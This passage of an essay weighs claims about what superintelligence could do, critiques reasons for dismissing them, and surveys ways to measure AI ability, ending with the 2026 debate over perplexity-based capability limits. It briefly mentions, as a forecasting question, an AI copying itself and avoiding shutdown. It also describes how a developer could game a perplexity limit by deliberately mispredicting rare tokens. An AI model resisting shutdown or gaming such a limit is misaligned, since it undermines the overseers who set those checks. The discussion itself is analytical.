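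Enhancement raises the same worry to a lesser degree. A child who grows into an engineer changes more than most proposed treatments would change an adult, yet people still regard the engineer as the same person. A patient who woke up with new tastes, new values and ten times the memory would be a harder case. If the changes were slow and patients could inspect and stop them, they could decide along the way whether to continue. An upload that destroys the brain would not give them that choice, and the law in most countries would probably treat it as a killing.

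### What the best technology could not give

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom leaves timing aside and imagines "technological maturity", a state in which people have almost all the control over nature that they could ever have. He thinks this would include most of the results above. People still couldn't all have everything they want, because some goods depend on other people not having them.

Even if anyone could own a magnificent yacht, only one person could own the longest. A molecular factory might copy a Vermeer so exactly that no instrument could tell the copy from the original, but a collector who wants the canvas that Vermeer touched would still want the original. A superintelligence could alter people so that they no longer cared about rank, which would end their frustration without giving them what they had wanted.

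Bostrom also sees a limit on abundance. Even if a civilisation spreads through space at nearly the speed of light, its resources grow no faster than the volume of an expanding sphere, which increases eightfold when the elapsed time doubles. A population that grows by 1% a year doubles every 70 years, so it must eventually outgrow this supply. Lasting wealth for each person would therefore depend on people agreeing to limit their numbers.

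Much of the book is about purpose. If machines do every job better, people no longer need to work. Bostrom adds that a drug could replace exercise and a direct change to the brain could replace study. He suggests that people might still value pleasure, rich experience, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and games and traditions that call for a human participant. People already run marathons although cars are faster. Whether these would be enough depends on what makes a life good, which greater ability alone doesn't settle.

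The table gives a verdict on each of the five claims. The times are rough judgements and start when a superintelligence exists.

| Claim | Physics and existence proof | Shortest plausible time | Resources and permissions | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending or greatly slowing ageing | Allowed. Some animals age very slowly, and treatments lengthen the lives of mice | About 10 years to show far fewer deaths among the old, and 70 to show lives of 150 years | Volunteers, long trials, approval and mass treatment | Very probable for slowing, less so for ending |
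| General manufacture atom by atom | Probably allowed for many stable structures. The ribosome is a partial proof | Perhaps a few years for the first tools, unknown for general use | New instruments, raw materials, and public consent to factories that multiply | Fairly sure of a wide range of products, unsure of any date |
| Turning lead into gold | Allowed, and already done | Already done. Saleable gold from mercury could take decades | An accelerator for lead, or fusion plants and enriched mercury | Certain that it is possible, doubtful that lead will ever pay |
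| Reviving people long dead | Perhaps allowed for well-preserved brains, with no existence proof. Impossible if the information is gone | Decades for preserved brains, never for the rest | Unbroken cold storage and consent given in advance | Unsure about preserved brains, almost certain about the rest |
| Raising intelligence or copying minds | Allowed as far as anyone knows. Exceptional people exist, but no human upload does | 5–10 years for modest gains, more than 10 for uploading | Trials, detailed scans, vast storage, and new law for uploads | Confident of modest gains, fairly confident that uploads could work, unsure whether the person survives |

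## Why such claims are dismissed

Many people reject claims like these without asking any of the five questions. When they hear that a superintelligence could end ageing, they reply that nobody could ever prove the claim wrong, that the companies making it have something to sell, or that it sounds like a religion. Only some of these replies are good reasons for doubt. An observation is evidence against a claim if it would be less likely were the claim true than if it were false. A long run of failed treatments is evidence against a cure, because treatments fail less often when a cure is within reach. A resemblance to science fiction is much weaker evidence, because an accurate description of today's world would have resembled science fiction a century ago.

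### Claims that cannot fail

Dean Ball accuses many people in AI safety of "extreme levels of hand-waviness" about what a superintelligence could do. He grants that most are too clever to say outright that it could do anything. But when someone doubts that it could manage a particular feat, he hears that of course it could, because it's a superintelligence.

If tens of thousands of experts could design a better clinical trial in ten years, then by definition so could a superintelligence. But nobody knows whether those experts could end ageing, so the definition doesn't tell us whether a superintelligence could. Someone who insists that any system that failed to end ageing wasn't intelligent enough has made it true by definition that a superintelligence could end ageing, so no result could count against the claim.

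Ball also objects to Yudkowsky's comparison of people facing a superintelligence to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. The twenty-first century would win because it already has aircraft and factories. The comparison therefore assumes that the superintelligence has already done a thousand years' worth of inventing and building, which is what anyone defending the comparison needs to show.

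Sceptics also make claims that no outcome could disprove. After each new cure, for example, a person could point to a disease that remains and repeat that "intelligence is not magic". Zvi Mowshowitz asks people who expect AI to stop short of superintelligence to write down the least impressive thing that AI will never be able to do. Their answers are claims that could turn out to be false.

### Old promises

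In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* notes that no machine could do this by 1985. McCreary's *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists other failed predictions, including Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that early researchers were optimistic partly because some of them thought it might be fairly easy to find out how the human mind works.

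This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Simon was wrong about how soon people could build a machine, not about what it could do once built. A computer did beat the world chess champion, thirty years later than he predicted, so anyone who concluded from the missed deadline that computers would never win was also wrong.

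The record also depends on whose forecasts you count. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls people who built their careers on the expectation that AI would become hugely important. He thought this was unwise at the time, but it worked out better than he could have imagined. But an essay about people who were right is as selective as a list of failed predictions. A search for systematic evidence of futurists' accuracy, published on the blog Cold Takes, mainly found that their record is hard to judge.

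### Who gains from the claim

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes testimony to the US Congress by Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI. She said that in policy conversations people often treat human-level AI as either a pipe dream or a marketing ploy. The suspicion of marketing is reasonable, because a company that profits from a claim might make it whether or not it was true. Suppose you think a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and that the company would make it with a probability of 90% if it were true and 80% if it were false. By Bayes' rule, hearing the company make the claim should raise your estimate only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%.

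When a company has a commercial interest in a claim, its word is almost no evidence for the claim, but the claim is no less likely than it was before the company spoke. The commercial interest also doesn't affect arguments that anyone can check, such as Amodei's reasoning about how experiments limit progress in biology. The central claims are also older than the companies. I. J. Good made his in 1965 and Bostrom made his in 1998, when nobody was selling such technology.

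Interests can also lead people to understate what AI will change. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, plays down the future to reassure audiences when he tells them that life will not change much after AI surpasses people. Not all critics of the AI companies doubt their sincerity. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, mentions OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public as a possible motive for reckless experiments, but he has come to think that a real commitment to futurist ideas explains more of the companies' behaviour.

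Newport mainly argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that enlarging today's language models won't be enough. If he is right, superintelligence will arrive later than AI companies expect, or never, but this doesn't affect what it could do if somebody built it.

### Several claims in one phrase

People who ask whether someone "believes in superintelligence" often combine several claims into one question. The phrase can mean that AI will keep improving quickly after it overtakes the best human experts, that it will then invent technology people can't understand, and that this technology will be far better than any they can understand. If you give the first claim a 70% chance, and each later claim a 70% chance assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is only 34%. A listener who finds each claim plausible can easily conclude that the whole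 is probable. Other people use the same phrase for a much more modest idea, such as a system that can do any job a person does at a computer.

The phrase also turns a forecast into a sign of which group someone belongs to, so people defend or attack the forecast as a whole. Some participants in these debates would rather ban the phrase and have each side name the specific predictions they disagree about. This is good advice, and it also saves believers from having to defend claims they never made.

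Having more parts makes a claim less likely if they are steps that must all succeed, but more likely if they are alternatives and only one needs to work. If there were five independent ways to slow ageing, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real approaches are not fully independent, since all five might fail for the same reason, such as cells being harder to repair than expected.

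### Religion, science fiction and the absurd

The comparison with religion has some basis. According to Fisher and Severini, the inventor Ray Kurzweil traces an exponential growth of order from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, which he calls our "destiny". He answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists. Newport accuses the AI companies of trying to summon a "digital God".

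Religions have promised many things that people later achieved by other means. Stories of miracles include restoring sight to the blind, and surgeons now do this routinely by removing cataracts. Comparing a claim to religion is useful only when it draws attention to a fault in the reasoning, such as being certain of a conclusion without knowing how it could come about, and critics can point out that fault without mentioning religion. In 1983 the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared a technological singularity inevitable, while writing that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". Decades earlier, the historian Henry Adams had extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that by 2025 the rate of progress would resemble a straight line to infinity.

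Yudkowsky uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for the habit of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike anything familiar. The habit is useful, since most claims that sound absurd are false. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* illustrates how it can go wrong with a man who hears about evolution and decides that monkeys turning into people is too absurd to think about. It quotes Yudkowsky's answer, which is that the heuristic becomes a bias in three circumstances:

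- You know the underlying laws, and they give a different answer. Most things fall when you let go of them, but you can calculate that a helium balloon will rise. Similarly, in 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced fraud charges over statements that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers did it two years later.
- You have good statistical evidence, and ignore it because the conclusion sounds odd.
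- The forecast reaches so far ahead that familiar patterns may not last. Yudkowsky thinks that fifty years is usually long enough for this.

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that, over the last few centuries, calling future developments absurd has worked out worse than saying "I don't know". That is a very strong claim. Suppose "absurd" means a 1% chance and "I don't know" means 50%. On the Good Judgment Project's scoring scale, someone who always says 1% does worse than someone who always says 50% only if more than a quarter of the absurd-sounding predictions come true. Nobody has counted them, but a quarter seems far too high once you include perpetual motion machines and miracle cures. It's therefore fair to start out doubtful of a claim that sounds absurd, but how it sounds should hardly matter once you have looked at the physics and the experiments.

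### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Experts have also declared things impossible shortly before someone did them. Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, sorted these mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact still being undiscovered.

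Clarke's best-known example of a failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as long, wide and high as the other. The larger weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. He inferred that the smallest possible machine would fly first, and that it would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". He thought carrying a person would require a new metal or a new force, two years before the Wright brothers flew.

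His geometry was correct, but he left out speed. The lift from a wing grows with its area and with the square of its speed, so the larger machine can carry its extra weight by flying about 41% faster. Carrying eight times the weight at that speed takes roughly 11 times the power. Size was therefore a real disadvantage, but a light enough engine could overcome it, and petrol engines were already becoming that light.

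Clarke cites the philosopher Auguste Comte as an example of a failure of imagination. Comte wrote in 1835 that people might measure the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never learn their chemical composition. He didn't know that each element absorbs and emits light at its own wavelengths. Astronomers could soon identify the elements in a star with a spectroscope, which separates light into its colours. Comte's mistake was to say "never" when he knew only that no existing method worked. Clarke doesn't blame him for failing to foresee the spectroscope.

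Someone who says that ageing can never be controlled because every treatment so far has failed is making Comte's mistake. But the chance of an unknown discovery doesn't support any particular claim, because discoveries can also show that something is impossible. Before Einstein, physicists had no good reason to think that people couldn't travel faster than light.

Clarke's examples are also one-sided, since he collected ideas that experts had wrongly rejected. Newcomb had already answered this kind of argument by pointing out that past wonders don't show that everything is possible, especially things people have long sought and never found. Mathematicians tried for thousands of years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, and eventually proved that the traditional methods can't do it.

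Clarke himself went too far the other way. He wrote that anything theoretically possible will be achieved if people want it enough, which confuses what physics allows with what people will do. In a lecture at Caltech in about 1970, he predicted that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001 and imagined specially bred apes working as servants. He also foresaw a screen in every home that could bring up newspapers from around the world. His good imagination led him to both the right and the wrong predictions, and he couldn't use it to tell them apart.

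### Judging what is impossible

Most people are poor judges of what a skilled person can do, let alone a machine. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (Expertium, 2025) gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, an expert at GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. In one video he recognises Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky, and Jordan from the pavement. Readers replied that the video shows only his most spectacular successes, and that he credits years of practice. This is a fair warning against treating him as typical, but he does have a skill that most people would have said was impossible.

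In 2025 the writer Scott Alexander tried the same task on o3, an OpenAI model much weaker than today's best, and described the test in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. A journalist had reported that o3 identified a Californian beach from a picture of sand, sea and a kite, and readers suspected that it had cheated. Alexander used one picture from Google Street View and old photographs that he had never put online. He removed the hidden data that can record a location and flipped each image left to right.

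| Photograph | Where it was taken | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks, with the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct, to within 8 km |
| Student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, offered only as an example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
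| Close-up of brown water | The Mekong, Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
| House | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The Nepal result requires little information, even though it looks like magic. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and a circle with a radius of 8 km covers about 200. Picking out the right circle therefore means choosing among roughly 740,000 possibilities, which takes about 20 yes-or-no questions. A photograph of rocks can contain that much information in their colour, their shape and the light. People who thought the task impossible assumed that there were no clues because they couldn't see any.

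Yet o3 failed on the lawn, where there may really have been too few clues, and it placed an ordinary house less accurately than an empty plain, which few people would have predicted. Other users also had mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* quotes one who tried five photographs and found that o3 put one of them on the wrong continent.

Alexander wanted to know whether a superintelligence would surprise us as a helicopter would surprise a chimpanzee that felt safe up a tree. The test doesn't show that it would, because the model relied on vegetation, rock and sky, as human players do, and may have been only about as good as the best of them. Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, reports a match in which the model narrowly beat a strong player over five rounds, although the player's guess was closer in three of them. Alexander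 thought the match's photographs were too easy to show which player was better. Still, the example shows that being unable to imagine how anyone could do something is weak evidence that nobody can.

### "Not omnipotent" does not mean "ordinary"

In August 2026 a commentator called Adi accused believers in superintelligence of a motte-and-bailey, the trick of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one whenever someone objects. In the exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the modest claim is that current research may lead to machines more intelligent than people, and the bold claim is that such machines could do anything. Someone who has argued only for the modest claim may then act as if they had established the bold one.

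Mowshowitz accepted that this happens but thought the reverse was more common. A critic hears that a superintelligence would far outperform people, points out that it wouldn't be omnipotent, and concludes that it would be a more or less normal technology. Adi had seen this too and agreed it was equally wrong.

Both arguments leave out the large range of ability between slightly better than people and all-powerful. A believer might argue that a superintelligence could end ageing because it would be a better biologist than any human, although being better may not be enough. A critic might argue that it wouldn't transform medicine because it couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, although doctors don't need that kind of forecast. A commenter on Newport's essay defined a superintelligent machine as one that never makes mistakes and surpasses people at everything, then used results in mathematical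 logic to argue that no such machine can exist. Even if the proof were sound, it wouldn't rule out superintelligence in the usual sense, which allows occasional mistakes.

Mowshowitz sorts people by how much ability they expect AI to have. Some accept only that AI can do what it already does. Others think it will be able to do far more, but expect bottlenecks to keep daily life recognisable, much as life in 1926 was not so different from life today. A third group, which includes Mowshowitz, expects it to do almost everything better than people within our lifetimes. He calls the middle position mistaken but reasonable, and would take it more seriously if progress clearly slowed for a sustained period. He thinks it unreasonable to believe that AI will stop improving now. The sorting helps show what someone expects, but it mixes ability with timing. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could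 do almost anything people can foresee, but that nobody will build one for 200 years, doesn't fit any of the three positions.

One of his readers offered a better version of the doubt by comparing intelligence to roundness. A ball can always be made rounder, but after a while this makes no practical difference. Similarly, if you calculate the Earth's circumference from its diameter using five decimal places of pi, the result is about 34 metres out. With ten decimal places the error is about a millimetre, and hardly anyone needs more precision than that. If intelligence were like this, it would have no upper limit, but there would be little reason to want more. The results in mathematics show that it isn't like this everywhere, but they don't show whether it is like this in medicine. Unlike a complaint about science fiction, this objection can be tested one field at a time.

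### When the two sides talked it through

If dismissal came mainly from misunderstanding, a long and careful discussion should reduce it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results of one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Its 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 worried participants were all experts. Over eight weeks, they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

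| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides hardly changed their forecasts, and many of the people who did change theirs gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Yet each group could summarise the other's case well. Both thought it very likely that "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would arrive this century. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

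The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of worried and sceptical participants by only about 1.2 percentage points. The two sides were mostly waiting for different evidence. The worried group's best questions tended to concern research on controlling AI, while the sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of new lethal technologies or of AI seeking power.

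Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started by observing that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. A commenter on the study suggested that temperament may not explain this difference, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who expects no break can point to the past.

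Another commenter thought it was a bad sign for the worried group that its arguments had not persuaded people with an excellent forecasting record. That is some evidence against the arguments, but the superforecasters earned their record on questions about the near future, not about 2100. The study was also small, concerned harm rather than benefits, and took place when AI was far weaker than it is now. Still, it suggests that people can understand a large claim about AI and reject it because they start from different assumptions about how quickly the world can change.

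### Leaving out the largest claims

Some advocates have responded to dismissal by claiming less. Mowshowitz still thinks possibilities such as an AI that designs self-replicating molecular machines are rather likely, but he has mostly stopped mentioning them because people attacked that claim and used it to dismiss everything else he had said. Such claims are harder to justify, and he doesn't need them to argue that advanced AI is dangerous. He compares this to arguing about James Bond as if Bond had only a gun. Bond's latest gadget may not work, but he certainly has a gun, and that is enough to make him dangerous.

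Leaving speculative technologies out of the argument is sensible when the subject is danger, because a modest ability may be enough to do terrible harm. It works less well for benefits. An AI with the skills of the best human scientists, running quickly and in many copies, would surely improve medicine. Whether it could stop ageing or build a house atom by atom depends on those technologies, so an argument that omits them can't settle the question.

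Advocates who state only the cautious case can also mislead listeners, who will underestimate what the advocates expect and may feel deceived on learning the rest. That makes the charge of a motte-and-bailey look justified. The advocates also can't later point to a success they never predicted, and nobody can hold them accountable if their unstated expectations prove wrong.

Kevin Kelly describes a similar problem on his blog The Technium as the futurist's dilemma, in which any believable prediction will be wrong and any correct one unbelievable. He exaggerates, since plenty of people correctly predicted that computers would keep getting cheaper and were believed. But an advocate who removes whatever an audience finds incredible makes the same mistake as someone who dismisses forecasts for sounding absurd, because both select forecasts by how they sound. An advocate who thinks molecular manufacturing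 has a 40% chance of working could say so and give the reasons.

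## Scales for ability beyond the human range

Anyone who gives a probability that a superintelligence could do something also has to say how able the superintelligence is. People often use a multiple, such as "ten times smarter than a human", but this has no fixed meaning because multiples only make sense on a scale with a true zero and equal units. For example, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water.

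IQ can't measure ability beyond the human range because it is a rank. Test-makers work out where a person stands among other people, then convert that position into a number on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in eight billion would have an IQ of 195, so higher scores don't match any position a living person could hold. The IQ of 1,000 in Dean Ball's example of an imaginary baby is therefore figurative.

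Counting correct answers doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a person gets 90% of an exam right and a machine gets 99%. The machine has 1.1 times as many correct answers, a tenth as many errors, and 11 times the odds of getting a question right. All three comparisons are accurate, but none of them tells us how many times more able the machine is.

### The Legg–Hutter score

The most general measure comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed it in 2007. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

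Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task μ that a computer could simulate, including games, conversations and scientific problems. V is the agent's expected total reward in the task, scaled between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the task, so each extra bit halves the task's weight.

If only three tasks existed, with programs of 2, 5 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A person who scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on them has a weighted total of 0.2407. A machine that matches the person on the two simpler tasks and scores 1 on the hardest has a total of 0.2416. It gets ten times the person's score on the hardest task, but its total is only 0.4% higher. A perfect agent would total only 0.2822, so by this measure nothing could be ten times as intelligent as the person.

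The formula doesn't involve people, so it would still apply to tasks that no human can do. However, nobody can calculate it. To find K, you would have to check whether any shorter program reproduces the task, but some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can give a very simple agent nearly the highest possible score.

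AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest score by definition, but nobody can compute what it would do either. Genewein and colleagues add that a specialised system may outscore AIXI on a particular set of tests, because AIXI is only guaranteed to score highest as the set of tasks becomes very broad. One could count only tasks that interest people, but then somebody has to choose them. The score works for the purpose Genewein and colleagues give it, which is to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum extending well past people. They do not use it literally.

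### Ratings from contests and tests

The Elo ratings used in chess give "ten times better" a meaning. If one player leads another by D rating points, the ratio of their expected scores is 10^(D/400), so a player who is 400 points ahead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. By this measure Stockfish, which leads Magnus Carlsen by 706 points, is about 58 times better than he is, though this doesn't imply that it thinks 58 times as well.

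Ratings can go far beyond the human range because machines can play each other. Suppose each of five new versions of a program scores 64% against the one before, which is a lead of 100 Elo points. The last is then 500 points above the original and should score about 95% against it. This assumes that a gain against the previous version holds against other opponents, but a program might gain points by exploiting a weakness that only its predecessor had.

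Elo also needs a contest with a clear winner. The rules of chess decide who has won even if no spectator understands the moves. Some websites calculate ratings for language models in much the same way, using users' votes for the better of two answers. But when voters can't understand the answers well enough to judge them, the ratings measure which model sounds better to them.

For tasks without opponents, researchers usually report the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. Such tests quickly stop distinguishing the best models because their scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is a typical example. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

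The research institute Epoch AI gets round this by combining many tests. Its method treats each test rather like an opponent. It estimates an ability C for every model and a difficulty D for every test, choosing the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that never took the same test can then share a scale, provided other models link their tests together. The units are arbitrary. In Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, an account of the framework, the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On the published index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025.

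A model with 150 points is therefore not 25% more able than one with 120. Comparing rates of progress makes more sense, just as water can warm twice as fast as before, although water at 40°C is not twice as hot as water at 20°C. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup coming in April 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a later estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. These comparisons assume that a point gained today represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024, which is hard to check.

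The index works beyond human ability only where somebody can write and mark a test. Mathematics is the easiest case, because a computer can check a proof that no person could have found.

### Time horizons

METR's scale uses a familiar unit, time. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets of tasks. One contains 66 simple steps from software work that take people one to 30 seconds, and another contains research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. METR measured how long human experts needed for each task, then recorded which tasks each model completed.

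A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If its horizon is h, its chance of completing a task that takes an expert a time t is roughly

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The hours are the expert's. The model itself may finish in minutes.

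According to Understanding AI, as of April 2026 the horizon had risen from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a 1,440-fold increase, or ten and a half doublings. But the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, a spread of nearly four doublings.

The range is so wide because a model's horizon is hard to locate without many tasks that the model fails, and long tasks are expensive to make. Timing three experts on each of 20 month-long tasks would take almost five years of paid work. Long tasks also differ from short ones in more than length. A 2025 forum post, *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, objects that the short tasks tend to be easy, while the long ones need specialist knowledge and problem-solving skill. The horizon therefore depends on several abilities, and a model could extend its horizon just by learning more about programming.

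A deeper difficulty is that the scale only works for tasks that people can also finish. A task that no person has ever completed has no human completion time. We would learn little from giving OpenAI's agents a horizon of 90 years because the Navier–Stokes problem had been open for that long, or from multiplying those years by the number of mathematicians who tried to solve it.

### Experts and years of work

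Claims about research often express ability as an amount of human work, as in "a century of progress in a decade", and DeepMind sets its bar for superintelligence the same way. The figure is an estimate of how many people it would take, and for how long, to get the same result. Unlike an index, this measure has a true zero. Ord notes that many models of AI progress similarly track efficiency to avoid the very difficult question of how to measure intelligence.

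Ten times as many researchers may not make progress ten times as fast, though, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If L people work at once, progress may be proportional to L^λ, with λ below 1. If λ were 1, doing a century of research in a decade would take ten times as many researchers. At 0.75 it would take about 22 times as many, and at 0.5 it would take 100 times as many. "Equal to a million scientists" could therefore describe very different amounts of progress, depending on λ.

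A "century" of progress is also ambiguous. It could mean 100 years of progress at today's pace, or the progress people would otherwise have made by the 2120s. If yearly progress grew by 2% a year, the second would be about three times the first.

These figures are always estimates, because nobody can observe what the experts would have done. They are still meaningful beyond the human range, as long as people could eventually have reached the same result. For some tasks, though, no number of people is enough. A thousand average chess players voting on each move do not play like a grandmaster, and nobody thinks Stockfish is equivalent to a very large committee of them.

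### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the n tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives the four words of "The kettle is boiling" probabilities of 0.25, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or 3.16. This is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about three words at each step. A better model might use the fact that the previous sentence was about tea to give "kettle" a probability of 0.2, which would lower the perplexity to 2.66. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or loss. With natural logarithms, it falls here from 1.15 to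 0.98.

Next-token prediction is scored against the text itself, so it needs no human comparison and can measure ability beyond the human range. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next token better than people did. A model can therefore be far better than people on this scale and still be worse than them at most jobs.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed figures for the company's own models, using its internal code as the test text.

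| Log-perplexity | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason usefully step by step |
| About 0.76 | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Unknown. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

If the numbers are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose only from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to produce new mathematics. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, however, the later model would assign a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times as high. Neither figure shows that models would begin to produce new mathematics at 0.76, and Pachocki admits that nobody could have known this beforehand. This is a serious weakness for forecasting, because the scale can show that models are improving but not what they will be able to do.

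Pachocki suggested that AI companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman backed the idea. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how intelligent a superintelligence becomes relative to people, and described perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ". They gave no number for the limits and did not explain how to convert perplexity into a distance from human ability.

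Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. He objected mainly that it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

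| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses. Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability without reducing perplexity. The two scientists disagree mostly about how much a limit can rely on a measure that misses such gains. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities despite coming out almost three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training.

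Kaplan also warned that companies would learn to game a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which they say must be possible to build. If one token in 200 contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of 10⁻³⁰, its log-perplexity rises by about 0.35. A model that would have scored 0.70 then scores 1.04, which is worse than GPT-3.5, although it has lost almost nothing of value. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than none. Gaming matters less for someone who only wants to track progress, because an honest developer could avoid the obvious tricks.

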